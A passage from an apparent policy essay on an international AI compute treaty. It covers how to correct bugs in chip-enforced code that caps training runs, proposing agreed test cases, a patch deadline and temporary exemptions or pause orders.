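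The Article 79 procedure would apply directly to code only if the code were part of the official text, though the parties could adopt a similar procedure for other policies. It has two drawbacks for chips. First, a state that benefits from a bug can object that the code is correct. Second, a corrected text normally replaces the faulty one from the beginning, so if the code had legal force, a correction could retroactively make a legal run a breach. Article 79 lets the parties decide otherwise, and the precedence clause could protect anyone who had relied on the old code in good faith.

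Agreed test cases would solve much of the first problem. The parties would attach a list of imaginary runs to the treaty, with the result that each should produce:

| Run | Required result |
|---|---|
| Approved for 8 × 10^23 FLOP, restarts after a crash at 4 × 10^23 | Continue |
| Uses 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, measured in readings of 9.89 trillion each | Halt |
| Uses exactly 10^24 FLOP, with both inspectors' approval | Continue |
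| Uses 6 × 10^23 operations in FP8 and 3 × 10^23 in FP32, with approval | Continue |

Lawyers can read the list of cases, and engineers can run it against every update. A policy that gives the wrong result on any case contains an error by definition, regardless of what any government would prefer. The last case also settles how to read "whichever is higher" in the draft's FLOP rule. The list would need its own procedure for adding cases that negotiators missed, since a negotiator who hadn't thought of crashes would have left out the first case.

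Legislative drafters already use test cases to check laws. According to the UNSW Allens Hub, test cases in New Zealand exposed clear inconsistencies between laws. The Jersey Legislative Drafting Office's *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026) describes how drafters in Jersey can change the facts of a scenario and check that a draft provision still gives the result they want.

Without test cases, the parties would have to define an error in words. The *DAO Model Law*, a template for regulating blockchain-based organisations, calls a bug or exploit a "Failure Event" if it stops an organisation from working or "fundamentally changes" its expected operation. Under a similar treaty definition, a government could argue that a 10% error in counting FLOP is not fundamental.

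### A duty to patch

A treaty should also require approvers to fix confirmed errors by a deadline. It could give them 14 days to sign a patch after a policy fails an agreed test, and let a smaller quorum approve the patch if one of them refuses. To prevent abuse of the smaller quorum, the patched policy should pass every agreed test and the patch should change nothing unrelated to the error. Auditors would have to check for unrelated changes.

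The Article IV pseudocode contains temporary remedies for both failures. A signed exemption could let the crashed run continue the next day, and a signed pause order could stop a run that the faulty counter had missed. Neither requires new code, but the officials who issue them would have to be available at short notice and willing to act. If either rival can veto an exemption, a developer with a legal run may have to wait for the patch.

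Publishing a patch can also show attackers where the old flaw was, and owners could exploit it until their old operating licences expired. If the error lets banned runs through, the approvers should therefore issue new licences requiring the corrected version at the same time as the patch.
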